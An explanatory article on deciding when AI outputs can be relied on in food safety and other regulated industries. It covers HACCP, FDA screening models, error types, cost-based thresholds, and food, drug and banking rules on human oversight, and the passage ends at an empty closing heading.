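# Deciding When to Trust AI Outputs in Food Safety and Other Regulated Industries

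## What AI tools produce in food safety and what it means to rely on it

Most artificial intelligence (AI) in food safety is machine learning, which is software that derives a rule from past examples, such as ten years of border inspections, and applies it to a new case. Deep learning, a branch of machine learning, uses many-layered neural networks that can work directly from images, spectra or text. Government agencies use these tools to choose which shipments to open, and laboratories use them to interpret instrument readings. More recently, food companies have started using language models, the text-trained systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, for safety paperwork. In every case, somebody has to decide whether to act on the output.

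Research on AI in food safety is young. In the journal *npj Science of Food*, a team from Wageningen Food Safety Research, a Dutch institute, and the Food and Agriculture Organization of the United Nations (FAO) reviewed 161 papers published up to April 2024. According to Food Safety Magazine's *FAO, Wageningen Researchers Review Broad Range of AI Food Safety Applications* (2026), the yearly number of papers rose from one in 2012 to 46 in 2023. Fifty-six papers dealt with microbes, and 33 of those aimed at better, faster or cheaper laboratory tests. Relatively few papers examined food businesses. The reviewers suspect that companies publish in white papers instead, or keep their results private, which leaves the public evidence weighted towards laboratories and government agencies.

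### Hazard analysis and critical limits

Many of these outputs feed into HACCP (Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points), the standard method food businesses already use to find hazards and control them at set steps. A dairy that pasteurises milk, for example, begins with a hazard analysis. It lists what could go wrong at each step from the farm tank to the bottle, then picks out the hazards that are likely and serious enough to need control, among them *Salmonella* and *Listeria* in the raw milk. Heating is the step that kills these bacteria, so the dairy makes it a critical control point and sets a critical limit, the measurable value that separates acceptable from unacceptable. This is commonly 72°C for at least 15 seconds. A sensor monitors the temperature, and if the milk is too cool, a valve sends it back for reheating. Record-keeping and verification (showing that the whole system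 works) complete the seven principles that APCER, a certification body, lists.

The international text on the method is the *General Principles of Food Hygiene* (2022), part of the Codex Alimentarius, the joint food code of FAO and the World Health Organization. An article in Food Safety Magazine explains that the text's 2020 revision calls for *validated* critical limits, so the dairy needs evidence that 72°C for 15 seconds controls the hazard. If an AI tool proposes a limit or drops a hazard from the list, the dairy needs the same standard of evidence for that change.

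### Numbers

The simplest kind of output is a quantity. A growth model estimates how many bacteria a food will contain after a given time at a given temperature, or how long the bacteria will take to start multiplying. Cells that survive heating or disinfection need time to repair themselves before they divide. *Artificial Intelligence for Food Safety* (van Meer, van der Velden and Takeuchi, 2025), an FAO report, lists a research model that predicts this delay for one type of *Salmonella* after heat and chlorine treatment. The report also covers a neural network that predicts the cadmium content of rice grown near a copper smelter.

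A predicted number needs a margin of error before anyone can use it. Handheld near-infrared instruments, which measure how a food absorbs light just beyond the visible range, can predict the fat or moisture content of meat and dairy in seconds. *Multimodal AI for Real‐Time Food Safety and Quality* (Chen, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) reports that the error is often about ±0.5% once the instrument is adjusted for the product. If a tool predicts a bacterial count of 1,000 cells per gram without a margin of error, the true count could be 500 or 50,000, which call for different actions.

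### Scores

Scores help staff decide which cases to examine first. Millions of food shipments enter the United States each year, and on a typical day a few inspectors at a port must choose five to seven containers to examine. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) built models that estimate the probability, from 0 to 1, that a sample will break the rules. A threshold determines which samples are flagged. FDA staff can set the threshold themselves or let the software derive it from the training data, and it varies with the hazard and with the staff and money available.

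The FDA's microbiology model uses more than ten years of import data, compliance records, and facts about the firms. How long a firm has been in business proved an important predictor. The agency tests each model in stages. Developers train it on 80% of the historical data and check it on the rest. If it does well, they run it on all active foreign supply chains, set the predictions aside while inspectors sample as usual, and then compare the predictions with the inspectors' results. Only a model that beats the existing baseline reaches field staff, who receive its predictions as advice. Van Meer and colleagues report accuracy of about 70 to 92% in the retrospective comparison and similar or better accuracy in live use. In the last quarter of 2024, inspectors took 184 violating samples primarily on a model's recommendation.

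Some of the other figures in the FDA's case study are less reliable. The microbiology model flagged 12% of 600,000 supply chains, but a later passage gives about 17% for the models in general and does not reconcile the two. The agency also credits its models with keeping 9.4 million people from harm. It did not count illnesses to get that number, but divided 47 million kilograms of food into 500-gram servings and multiplied by an assumed illness rate of 10%. The same food had a declared value of 9.1 million dollars, or about 19 cents a kilogram, which seems very low and suggests that one of the inputs may be wrong. FAO states that it has not necessarily tested, validated or endorsed any of the five country cases in the report.

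Scores can also guide restaurant inspections. In a 2018 study that van Meer and colleagues describe, Sadilek and colleagues used anonymised phone data to find people who searched online for food poisoning symptoms and see where they had eaten. For each restaurant, they calculated the share of visitors who later made such searches. The method identified problem venues more than three times as well as existing methods.

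### Classes

A classifier puts each item into one of a few categories, such as contaminated or clean. Chen and colleagues cite a camera system that identified foreign fragments on fresh-cut vegetables with 98.3% accuracy and took as little as 2.6 milliseconds per image, fast enough for a production line. They also cite work in which hyperspectral imaging, which records hundreds of wavelengths for every pixel, identified fungus-infected cereal kernels with over 90% accuracy. Accuracy was only somewhat above 80% for classifying the level of mycotoxins, the poisons that such fungi produce. The lower figure is more relevant to safety because the consumer's risk depends on the toxin. Results like these come largely from controlled trials, and Chen and colleagues found few long-term deployments across several sites.

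An Italian classifier now in official use predicts from the genome of a *Listeria* bacterium whether it came from meat or another kind of food. Investigators who find the bacterium in a patient can use the prediction to decide where to start looking. The Istituto Zooprofilattico Sperimentale, a public veterinary institute, first trained models to choose among seven food categories. Early results on balanced sets of American samples were promising, but accuracy fell sharply on Italian samples. The institute then reduced the categories to two, meat and non-meat, and accuracy rose to 85%. Italy's national reference laboratory can now use the result for rapid assessments.

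That 85% is for an easier task than the original one, because a random guess is right one time in two with two categories but one time in seven with seven. The case study also does not give the proportion of Italian samples that came from meat. If most did, a program that always answered "meat" would also do well.

### Text

Language models produce or rework documents. Britain's Food Standards Agency receives 40,000 analytical test results a year as written reports, and staff used to extract the findings by hand. The agency now uses OpenAI's GPT to turn the free text into a table. This is harder than it looks because "no milk protein was detected" and "milk protein was detected" differ by one word but mean opposite things. AI-cleaned data also go into a separate scoring model that doesn't use AI and helps set how often officials check animal products at the border. An extraction error could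 therefore affect a border decision even if no one at the border has used an AI tool.

Another of the agency's systems sorts food alerts from around the world. Staff using it noticed a growing number of alerts about *Listeria* in enoki mushrooms. Britain had reported no outbreak, but the alerts prompted targeted sampling, and laboratory tests found high levels of the bacterium. Singapore's food agency has developed a similar monitor for international news. Ireland's food agency has built a language model that retrieves and summarises documents, and it tests its tools away from live operations before considering them for wider use.

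Companies go further and have language models draft the safety plan itself. The evidence comes from a Food Safety Magazine survey of 141 people, more than half of them food safety or quality staff, reported in *Insights on Artificial Intelligence Use in Food Safety* (Ferguson, 2026). Of the respondents, 41% said their organisation uses AI in food safety or manufacturing. They mostly named language models, and the uses included hazard analysis and drafting HACCP plans. One person described AI as "like a member of the HACCP team. In fact, the only member." Another knew of companies that let AI do the hazard analysis where staff did not understand why the controls existed. The 41% may be too low, because several people who answered "no" also described using such tools themselves.

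Even a random sample of 141 would have a margin of error of about eight percentage points, and respondents to a trade survey select themselves. Ferguson does not say how the magazine found them. He drafted the column in less than an hour with Perplexity, an AI search tool, and writes that he always has to verify its output because it still makes errors. The survey is decent evidence that people in food plants use language models for HACCP work, but weak evidence of how many do. No expert graded the plans, so the survey offers only users' impressions of their quality. About two-thirds of those who answered the question reported measurable improvements, nearly all of them time savings.

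### Reliability for a stated decision

About 71% of respondents also said they feel able to trust the data and answers they get from AI, and many added that they check the answers first. Trust in this sense is a feeling, and it can change even if the tool stays the same. A quality manager may come to trust a chatbot because it writes fluently, or distrust a sound growth model because it is new.

An AI output is reliable for a stated decision if its errors in that use are rare and mild enough to be acceptable. At 85%, the Italian classifier may well be reliable for choosing which foods to ask patients about first, but it would be poor grounds for recalling a named product. *Generative and Foundation-Model Artificial Intelligence in Food Safety Analysis* (Bahroun and Abdeljaouad, 2026), a systematic review, similarly warns that good computational performance does not establish readiness for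 decisions.

Developers quote average accuracy more readily than any other figure, but it can be badly misleading when contamination is rare. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 batches are contaminated. A program that calls every batch clean is 99% accurate, yet it misses all 10 contaminated batches. Real food data are similarly skewed, because most samples contain little contamination. According to Food Safety Magazine, the Wageningen and FAO reviewers warn that models built on such data can recognise low-risk cases well but rare dangerous ones poorly.

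Explainability is a separate property. The FDA chose classical machine learning over deep learning so that it could explain its decisions openly. It uses SHAP values, which show how strongly each input pushed a prediction up or down. An inspector can use them to see that a shipment scored high partly because the importer is a new firm, but finding out whether the shipment contains *Salmonella* still takes a laboratory test. Explanations can help with reliability indirectly by exposing a model that relies on something irrelevant, such as how one office fills in its forms.

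### Ranking, probability and the direction of error

Discrimination and calibration are easy to confuse. *Discrimination* is how well a model's scores rank risky cases above safe ones. *Calibration* is how closely its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, about 20% of the shipments that a well-calibrated model gives a 20% chance of contamination turn out to be contaminated. A model can discriminate well and still be poorly calibrated. If it doubled every probability, the ranking would not change, and an inspector with time for five containers would open the same five. But the doubling could change the decisions of a manager who releases any batch with a risk below 1%, because that rule depends on the probability itself.

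A tool can lose either quality when it is used in a new setting. *Distribution shift* is a difference between the data a model was built on and the data it meets in use. The Italian institute probably ran into this when it went from American to Italian samples, though its team also suspected uneven sample numbers across food types and wrong labels on some samples, which nobody can check in retrospect. Shift can also happen within one factory, after a tool has passed its tests. Chen and colleagues mention new harvests, new suppliers, changed recipes, and sensors whose baseline readings drift over months.

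A *fail-dangerous error* makes a hazard look smaller than it is, and a *fail-safe error* makes it look larger. An average accuracy figure counts both kinds equally. A growth model fails dangerously when it predicts slower growth than occurs, and a drafted HACCP plan does so when it leaves out a hazard. Including an unnecessary control in the plan is a fail-safe error that wastes money and effort. In the British test reports, misreading "milk protein was detected" as "not detected" could expose someone with a milk allergy, while the reverse mistake might lead to a needless repeat test.

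## Defining the decision and the cost of being wrong

Because reliability depends on the decision, a company should write down what it will do with an output before it looks at any performance figure. A team that has already seen a tool score 92% will find it easy to conclude that it only needed 90%.

The written statement has to cover the *context of use*, which is the specific question the output helps to answer and the output's role in answering it. An example is ranking today's shipments so that inspectors can choose which five to open. "Improve food safety" is too vague because nobody could tell what would count as a wrong answer. The statement also has to include how much error the company can tolerate, separately for fail-dangerous and fail-safe errors.

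### The FDA's seven steps

Drug regulation offers a detailed procedure for this. FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) is draft guidance for companies that use AI to produce evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. It adapts an engineering standard for computer models of medical devices. In the press release announcing the draft, the FDA (2025) reported more than 500 drug submissions with AI components since 2016.

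The FDA guidance is not binding and still appears to be a draft. The US health department's database listed it as "Draft Guidance" in July 2026, and no final version seems to have come out by early December. Bilodeau (2026) reports in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* that the agency's commissioner and chief AI officer have both left. The acting commissioner says AI remains a top priority, but Tala Fakhouri, whom the draft lists as a contact, told Bilodeau it was unclear who now leads the work across the agency.

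Steps 1 to 3 are to state the question, define the context of use, and assess the risk. The FDA illustrates these steps with two invented cases. In one, a drug under trial can cause a life-threatening reaction, and every participant in earlier trials spent 24 hours in hospital after a dose. The company now wants to use a model to identify low-risk participants, who would go home instead. It would rely only on the model's output to decide who stays. In the other, a camera system checks how full each vial of an injectable drug is, and staff also measure the volume in a sample of vials from every batch.

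The FDA uses *model risk* to mean the chance that an output leads to a wrong decision that harms someone. It combines two ratings. *Model influence* is how much weight the model's output has relative to other evidence. *Decision consequence* is how serious the result of a wrong decision would be, taking into account how likely that result is. The hospital case rates high on both, so its model risk is high. The vial case also has a high consequence rating, because a wrongly filled vial can cause a dosing error. But the FDA rates the model's influence low because of the sample measurements, so the model risk is medium. An extra test can lower a model's influence, but it doesn't change the consequence rating, which doesn't depend on how the company uses the model.

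The low rating for the vials deserves some caution. Measuring a sample will reveal a filling machine that underfills the whole batch. But if only one vial in 1,000 is underfilled, a sample of 20 has about a 2% chance of including one, so the camera is almost the only check. Food has the same problem, because bacteria are often spread unevenly through a lot and a few samples can miss them. The statement of use should list the errors that the other evidence would catch.

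Step 4 is a plan for testing the model, including the acceptance criteria it must meet, which should be stricter when the risk is higher. The company carries out the plan in step 5 and reports the results in step 6, along with any departures from the plan. In step 7 it decides whether the model is adequate. If the model falls short, the company can:

- bring in other evidence, so that the model has less influence
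- test more rigorously, or add data to improve the model
- add controls that reduce the risk
- change the modelling approach
- reject or revise the context of use.

Lowering the criteria is not on the list.

A clear context of use is also one of the ten principles in the FDA's *Guiding Principles of Good AI Practice in Drug Development*, which the agency developed with the European Medicines Agency, and it appears in its draft guidance on alternatives to animal tests. According to National Law Review's *Beyond Animal Testing*, the FDA warns that its past review of a method does not amount to general approval. A food company could apply the same caution when a supplier says that another plant already uses the tool.

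### Ordering inspections and releasing product

Suppose the same model, with the same accuracy, does two jobs. At a port, it ranks shipments by their probability of contamination, and inspectors open the top five. If it ranks a contaminated shipment too low, that shipment goes unexamined, as most do anyway. In a factory, the model releases every lot with a low enough probability, and no one tests those lots, so a contaminated lot with a low score goes straight to the shops.

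Eating contaminated food has the same consequence in both settings, but the model has far more influence in the factory. *Artificial Intelligence in Postharvest Food Safety Control of Animal-Source Foods*, by Bittsánszky, Bilicki and colleagues (2026), reviews tools for meat, milk, eggs and seafood and reaches a similar ranking. It places some uses closest to regulatory readiness, including flagging visible defects for a person to examine and choosing where to sample. It finds uses least defensible when a model directly releases or condemns product, or extends its shelf life, without continuing comparison against a reference method (the accepted test, such as a laboratory culture) and a defined fallback. This is a narrative review, so the ranking rests on the reviewers' judgement of the literature rather than on pooled data.

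The FDA describes its own plans for food in similar terms. In November 2026 it said that AI outputs, including those for import screening, would inform its food staff's expertise and not replace it, according to Keller and Heckman's *FDA Publishes Update on Use of “Super Intelligence” in Human Foods Program* (2026). (An executive order of September 2026 told US agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence".)

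Ranking suppliers can also do harm. If a model underrates the risk from one kind of supplier, inspectors stop sampling those suppliers, and no test results correct the mistake. Staff may also start to treat a low rank as proof that a supplier is safe. A related problem appears in an August 2026 FDA discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback On Regulatory Approach For Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* explains that the agency suspects there may be no sharp line between giving information and directing action. A statement of use should therefore also specify what the output is *not* for.

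### Deriving the threshold

A tool that sorts lots into "hold" and "release" needs a threshold on p, the model's estimate of the probability that a lot is contaminated. Holding a clean lot is a false positive, and its cost, C_FP, includes storage, a laboratory test and lost shelf life. Releasing a contaminated lot is a false negative, and its cost, C_FN, includes the recall and the illnesses. Both costs are measured relative to making the right choice, so C_FN excludes the value of the contaminated food if the plant would have had to destroy it either way.

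If the plant holds the lot, it wastes C_FP only when the lot is clean, which has probability 1 − p. If it releases the lot, it incurs C_FN with probability p. Holding is therefore cheaper on average when

p × C_FN > (1 − p) × C_FP

Collecting the terms in p on one side gives p × (C_FP + C_FN) > C_FP, so the plant should hold the lot when

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

Say a needless hold costs $5,000 and a missed contaminated lot costs $195,000. The threshold for holding a lot is then a contamination probability of 5,000 / (5,000 + 195,000), or 2.5%. If a lot has a 1% probability of contamination, holding it has an expected cost of $4,950 and releasing it has an expected cost of $1,950, so the plant releases it. At 5%, holding has an expected cost of $4,750 and releasing $9,750, so the plant holds it.

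The threshold is far below 50% because one missed lot costs as much as 39 needless holds. Most of the lots a plant holds under this rule may well be clean, and that alone doesn't mean the model is failing.

The formula works only if the probabilities are right and holding a lot always catches the contamination. A badly calibrated model can put lots on the wrong side of the 2.5% line. If the laboratory test finds only 80% of contaminated lots, holding prevents only 80% of C_FN, and the threshold rises to 5,000 / 161,000, or about 3.1%. Improving the test is a better response to this than releasing more food. The plant must also have room to hold every lot above the line. If it doesn't, it can hold only the riskiest ones.

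### Setting acceptance criteria in advance

A plant can use the same costs to decide what to require of a tool. Suppose 10 of its 1,000 lots a year are contaminated. Tool A catches nine of them and needlessly holds 90 clean lots. Tool B catches five and needlessly holds 20. Tool B is more accurate, at 97.5% against 90.9%, but its errors cost $1,075,000 a year, compared with $645,000 for tool A.

The plant could therefore decide, before it sees any results, that a tool must catch at least 90% of contaminated lots and hold no more than 10% of clean ones. The FDA's draft gives no such figures, so each company has to choose and defend its own. Food research often skips this step. Bittsánszky and colleagues write that one typical weakness of published studies is that their thresholds aren't linked to any action. They want future studies to specify in advance the control objective, the reference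 method, the threshold and the corrective decision.

### Objections to the cost calculation

Some limits cannot be traded off in this way. If the law requires a dairy to heat milk to 72°C for 15 seconds, the dairy cannot sell milk that reached only 70°C, even if a model estimates the risk at 0.1%. The FDA's drug guidance likewise leaves existing law in force, and a manufacturer's quality control unit remains responsible for the product regardless of the camera system's output.

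Regulators' limits for contaminants work similarly. DLA Piper's *Food And Beverage News And Trends* (2026) lists the action levels for cadmium in baby food that the FDA proposed in October 2026, including 10 parts per billion for most fruit and vegetable products and 45 for dry infant cereals. These levels are drafts, not law, but they are set as concentrations and don't change with one producer's recall costs. The formula could still help a producer decide whether a predicted 8 parts per billion is uncertain enough to justify a laboratory test. If the limit of 10 were binding and the test showed 12, the costs would no longer affect the decision.

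Another objection is that the people who fall ill do not set C_FN. Suppose the plant would pay only $45,000 of the $195,000, and consumers would bear the rest in sickness and lost wages. If the plant counts only its own share, its threshold becomes 5,000 / 50,000, or 10%, and it will release lots with a 9% chance of contamination. In practice, the gap between the plant's share and the total may be large, because many cases of food poisoning are never traced to a product. A partial remedy is to count all the harm, whoever bears it, and to have someone outside production set C_FN.

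That remedy still puts a price on illness. Some people will reject any calculation in which enough needless holds can outweigh a death. They could instead limit the share of contaminated lots that go undetected and choose the cheapest arrangement that meets that limit.

The estimates are also uncertain, and few plants could defend a C_FN of $195,000 to within a factor of two. If C_FN doubles to $390,000, the threshold falls to 5,000 / 395,000, or about 1.3%, and a lot with a 2% probability moves from release to hold. Doubling the cost of a missed lot roughly halves the threshold whenever that cost is far higher than the cost of a needless hold. The plant will make the same decisions with either figure if nearly all its lots have probabilities below 0.5% or above 10%. If many fall between 1% and 3%, the plant needs a better estimate, and the cautious course is to hold those lots until it has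 one.

The correct input to the formula is the average cost of a missed lot rather than the typical cost, because the formula compares expected costs and the average accounts for rare disasters. Suppose nine in ten missed lots cost $100,000 each, but the tenth causes an outbreak that costs $5 million. The typical cost of $100,000 gives a threshold of 4.8%, while the average cost of $590,000 gives 0.8%.

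### Overruling the output, and doing without it

A statement of use should also name the person responsible for the decision. In April 2026 the FDA sent a warning letter to a drug manufacturer that had used an AI tool to write its specifications, manufacturing procedures and control records. According to Mondaq's *FDA Moves On Two Fronts*, investigators found gaps in the company's process validation, and company representatives allegedly said they did not know about the requirements because the AI had not flagged them.

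Overruling a model in order to hold a lot risks a needless delay, while overruling it in order to release one risks an illness, so it makes sense to let more people do the former. The plant also needs a rule for days when a sensor or the network fails and no output arrives. A completed statement for an imaginary smoked-salmon plant could read:

> The model estimates the probability that a finished lot of smoked salmon contains *Listeria monocytogenes*. The quality team uses the estimate only to decide whether to hold the lot for laboratory culture before dispatch. Nobody may use a low estimate to skip routine sampling, extend shelf life or answer a complaint. Missing a contaminated lot has serious consequences, and the model's influence is high because routine sampling covers only one lot in ten. The plant holds every lot with an estimate above 2.5%. This threshold assumes that a needless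 hold costs $5,000 and a missed lot costs $195,000, including harm to consumers. The food safety manager is responsible for the decision and reviews both costs every January. Before adoption, the model must flag at least 90% of culture-positive lots and no more than 10% of culture-negative lots, in a test on lots not used to build it. Any shift supervisor may hold a lot that the model would pass. Only the food safety manager may release a lot that the model flagged, and only after a negative culture. A positive culture blocks release whatever the estimate. If the estimate is missing or relies on incomplete sensor data, the plant holds the lot and tests it.

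## What regulators require before an output is used

No food regulation requires a statement of use like the salmon plant's. The law does specify some of what such a statement would contain, mainly who must approve a safety plan and what evidence a control needs. The texts that deal directly with models are mostly guidance or drafts, and the most detailed come from drug manufacturing and banking. A regulator can penalise a company for breaking a regulation, but guidance describes good practice and isn't binding, and a draft may change before it takes effect.

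### Food law in the United States

Most American food plants follow Part 117 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations, which the FDA enforces. Part 117 requires a written food safety plan, which resembles a HACCP plan but also covers cleaning, allergens and suppliers. A "preventive controls qualified individual" must prepare the plan or oversee its preparation. This person has either completed training equivalent to an FDA-recognised course or learned the work on the job. The plant's owner, operator or agent in charge then signs the plan, and again after every change.

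Part 117 does not mention AI. A company may use a language model to write the first draft, but the draft has to meet the same requirements as any other. The qualified individual still has to oversee the work, and that role requires a person with training or experience, so software cannot fill it. In its April 2026 warning letter, the FDA took the same approach to drugs and held the company's quality unit to its ordinary duties.

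The qualified individual must also carry out or oversee validation, which means obtaining and evaluating scientific evidence that a control works when staff apply it properly. Suppose a peanut butter maker roasts its peanuts to kill *Salmonella*, and a model suggests a shorter roast to save energy. That change could weaken the control, so the company has to validate the roast again. Published studies may be enough if they cover similar peanuts and roasters. Otherwise, the company has to run its own study.

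Validation can miss two kinds of error in a plan drafted by software. It tests controls against the hazards in the plan, so if the draft omits a hazard, there is no control to validate. Part 117 also exempts allergen controls, sanitation controls, supplier programmes and the recall plan from validation, so a drafted changeover procedure that leaves traces of milk on a shared line might never be validated. In both cases, much depends on whether the qualified individual notices the error.

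The Department of Agriculture regulates meat and poultry plants under Part 417 of Title 9. Only someone with HACCP training may develop or reassess a plant's HACCP plan, and the plant must repeatedly test whether its critical limits, monitoring and corrective actions work. Under the department's guidance, a plant should have scientific support for each control and data showing that the plant can achieve it. A language model that finds a good study for a cooking temperature has supplied at most the scientific support.

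Part 417 allows the trained person to start from a generic plan and adapt it, so a company could argue that an AI draft is just another template. That seems fair as far as the duty to adapt it goes. But specialists have usually reviewed a published template, while a chatbot may write a different plan each time someone asks. (The salmon plant would come under a separate FDA seafood regulation, which also reserves plan development for someone with HACCP training or equivalent experience.)

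### Human ownership of decisions in Britain

British food businesses must keep procedures based on HACCP, under hygiene rules that the UK inherited from the European Union. A business prosecuted for selling unsafe food has a defence under the Food Safety Act 1990 if it proves that it took all reasonable precautions and exercised all due diligence. If it relied on an AI tool, it would have to show that doing so was reasonable.

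The Food Standards Agency (FSA) asked its scientific advisers whether AI changes any of this. The FSA Science Council's *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Food Safety and Authenticity* (2025) drew partly on a June 2025 workshop where businesses, regulators, academics and developers discussed four scenarios, including compliance checks for manufactured foods and the detection of diseased animals in abattoirs. The Council reported broad consensus that existing law can cope with the AI systems now known, and it did not call for new legislation. It acknowledges that evidence from large-scale industrial use is still limited.

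The FSA Science Council recommends that humans make all safety-critical decisions and that each safety process have a named owner who is competent for the role. The Council advises that AI may analyse data or detect anomalies but must not replace human judgement at HACCP decision points.

Taken literally, this would rule out some useful automation. A pasteuriser's valve already sends cool milk back without human approval, and a person could not keep up with a camera that inspects an image in 2.6 milliseconds. A more workable reading is that a named person sets the rule based on good evidence and is responsible for the results, while the machine applies the rule.

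The Council also recommends logs that separate AI outputs from human decisions. In the salmon plant, such a log might show that the model estimated a 4% probability of contamination for one lot, that the plant held the lot, and that the food safety manager released it after a negative culture. An entry that reads only "released" would not show whether the manager saw or considered the estimate. The company would then find it harder to prove due diligence, and it could not count how often its staff overrule the model.

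The Council thinks suppliers should work with the food business to provide tools validated on real business data rather than invented examples. But the business cannot transfer legal responsibility for the food to the supplier, so it needs a contract that gives it access to the test results and notice of updates.

### Food tools and the EU AI Act

EU food law also makes businesses responsible for food safety and HACCP-based procedures, and requires training for the people who develop those procedures. The EU's AI Act covers AI more generally and reserves its heaviest duties for "high-risk" systems. Those duties include risk management, automatic logging, human oversight and accuracy requirements.

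Article 6 of the Act classifies AI as high-risk in two ways. The first covers AI that is itself a product under the laws listed in Annex I, or a safety component of one, if that product needs an outside body's assessment. Annex I includes laws on toys, lifts and medical devices, but not food law. The second covers uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, credit scoring and the border control of people, but food safety is not among them. A model that predicts *Listeria* in salmon or drafts a HACCP plan is therefore not high-risk merely because of its food-safety purpose.

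Some tools in a food plant could qualify for other reasons. Annex III includes systems that monitor and evaluate workers' behaviour, so a camera that scores each employee's handwashing might count. Machinery rules could apply to an AI component that stops a slicer when a hand comes near.

In 2026, lawmakers postponed the high-risk duties for those tools. According to IntuitionLabs, a software company, the duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 to AI in Annex I products. The original dates were 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027, respectively.

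The AI Act's risk categories don't reflect the harm a wrong output could do through food. The Act classifies a system that assesses a person's credit as high-risk, but not one that releases ready-to-eat fish to thousands of shops. The fish producer is still responsible if it sells unsafe food, but neither food law nor the AI Act specifies how accurate its model must be.

### The draft rules for drug manufacturing

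EU inspectors judge drug factories against a published guide to good manufacturing practice (GMP), the quality rules that drug makers follow. The European Commission and the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S), a network of national inspectorates, have proposed adding an annex on AI to the guide. The draft, *Annex 22*, covers critical uses, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. It would not apply to food, but a food company could use most of it as a checklist.

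The draft allows only static, deterministic models for critical uses. A static model does not change during use. If the salmon plant's model were retrained every night on the day's results, Tuesday's tests would be weak evidence of how Friday's version performs. A deterministic model always gives the same output for the same input. The draft uses "probabilistic" for models that might give different outputs for the same input, which is confusing because a deterministic model can still output a probability, such as 3.1% every time it receives the same sensor readings.

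The draft also bars generative AI, including language models, from critical uses. Drug makers may use it for non-critical uses if qualified staff take responsibility for checking that each output suits its purpose.

Before testing begins, someone who knows the manufacturing process must approve a description of the model's intended use and its acceptance criteria. The description covers the common and rare inputs the model will receive, grouped by factors such as site, equipment or type of defect. The model must also perform at least as well as the process it replaces. For example, if inspectors working by eye catch 92% of cracked vials, the model must catch at least 92%.

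A company can apply that rule only if it knows how well its people perform now. Drapeau (2026) writes in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP* that most organisations have never measured this. Few food companies could say how often their HACCP teams overlook a hazard. Matching the old process may be too low a standard if that process was poor, so the criteria should still depend partly on the consequences of each kind of error.

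The rules on test data are the strictest part. The data must represent every subgroup and be large enough to give statistical confidence. Their labels (the recorded right answers) need independent checks, for instance by several experts or a laboratory. Developers must never have had access to the test data, and the company must record when and how often it uses the data. The number of uses matters because developers who test 20 versions of a model on the same samples and keep the best may only have found the one that best fits those samples.

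Approving the test results also requires reviewing which input features drove the model's decisions. The system should log a confidence score for each output where applicable. When confidence is very low, the company should consider having the model answer "undecided", so a person or laboratory can take over the case.

The draft allows a company to test a model less thoroughly when an operator makes the final decision, but the company must describe the operator's responsibility, monitor how consistently the operator performs and keep records of the reviews. In some cases, the operator may have to check every output.

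Reviewers can miss errors even when they check every output. *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, by the consultant Sachin Bhandari in Pharmaceutical Online, describes a drug company's tool that classified manufacturing incidents by risk. The quality team approved each classification, and each looked reasonable. When the company compared several months of results by site, it found that the tool had rated every incident at one site medium or low, although some should have been high. The model was trained on data from a factory that made sterile products, while this site did packaging, and it scored incidents lower when words such as "sterile" were missing.

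Testing each site as a subgroup would probably have exposed the problem earlier. The company now requires a formal assessment before anyone uses the tool at a site whose data was not used to train it. Bhandari's account covers one unnamed client, so it doesn't establish how common such failures are, but it shows that approving outputs one at a time can hide a pattern.

### Independent challenge in banking

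Banks have long used models to decide whom to lend to and how much money to hold against losses. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, issued SR 11-7, guidance on managing the risk that these models are wrong. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced SR 11-7 in April 2026 and kept its best-known idea, "effective challenge".

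Effective challenge is critical review by people with the expertise to find a model's faults, enough independence to be objective, and enough standing in the organisation to get the faults fixed. In a food plant, a production manager whose bonus depends on shipments lacks the independence to review a model used to release lots. A junior microbiologist might have the expertise and independence but lack the authority to stop its use. A small plant could ask an outside laboratory to do the review, if someone senior agrees in advance to act on the findings.

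Under the guidance, banks should also consider models together, because several can fail at once if they share data or assumptions. If the salmon plant bought a second model trained on the same sensor readings, a drifting thermometer could cause errors in both, so a laboratory culture would be a much better check.

When a bank buys a model, the supplier may withhold the code and data. The Federal Reserve still expects the bank, or an outside party, to validate the model and compare its outputs with actual results over time. Food companies that buy software are in much the same position.

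These rules have little legal force. They are mainly relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) says that regulators will not criticise a bank merely for not following them. Regulators can still act if poor management of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

The April guidance leaves out generative AI and agentic AI (systems that take actions on a user's behalf) because they are new and changing quickly, but it does not ban them. In November 2026 the OCC gave its examiners a separate framework that covers them. Arnold & Porter's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For Bank Use Of “Super Intelligence”* (2026) explains that this framework isn't binding either, and that it calls for stronger controls where failure would have worse consequences. It also warns that suppliers may add AI features to products a bank already uses,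 and suggests requiring notice when they do.

### How the regimes compare

| Regime and status | Who is responsible | Evidence required | Models excluded | Records required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US food: law in force | The plant, with a trained or experienced person developing or overseeing the plan | Scientific evidence that controls work; meat plants also need in-plant data | None | Signed plan, validation evidence, monitoring results |
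| UK food: law in force, plus the Science Council's advice | The food business; the advice adds a named, competent owner | HACCP evidence; the advice adds validation on real business data | None, but the advice reserves safety-critical decisions for humans | HACCP records; the advice adds logs that separate AI outputs from human decisions |
| EU food: law in force | The food business | Evidence that HACCP-based procedures are effective | None specific to food safety | HACCP records suited to the size of the business |
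| EU drug manufacturing: draft Annex 22 | The manufacturer, with a process expert for the acceptance criteria | Independent test data and criteria set in advance | Changing, non-repeatable and generative models in critical uses | Test data, access logs, decisive features, confidence scores, human reviews |
| US banking: non-binding guidance | The bank, with independent challengers | Validation and comparison with actual results | None banned; generative and agentic AI fall outside the April guidance | Model inventory and documentation |

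Every regime holds the company responsible, whoever supplied the software. The regimes differ mainly in what the evidence must cover. Food law requires evidence about the control, such as the roasting step, which a company can often obtain without examining the model. This works when the model proposes a new roasting time, because the company validates the new roast before using it. It works less well when the model decides which lots to release, because each output is then a new decision that no earlier validation covers. Annex 22 and the banking guidance are most useful to a food company for decisions of this kind.

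### The case for and against excluding generative models

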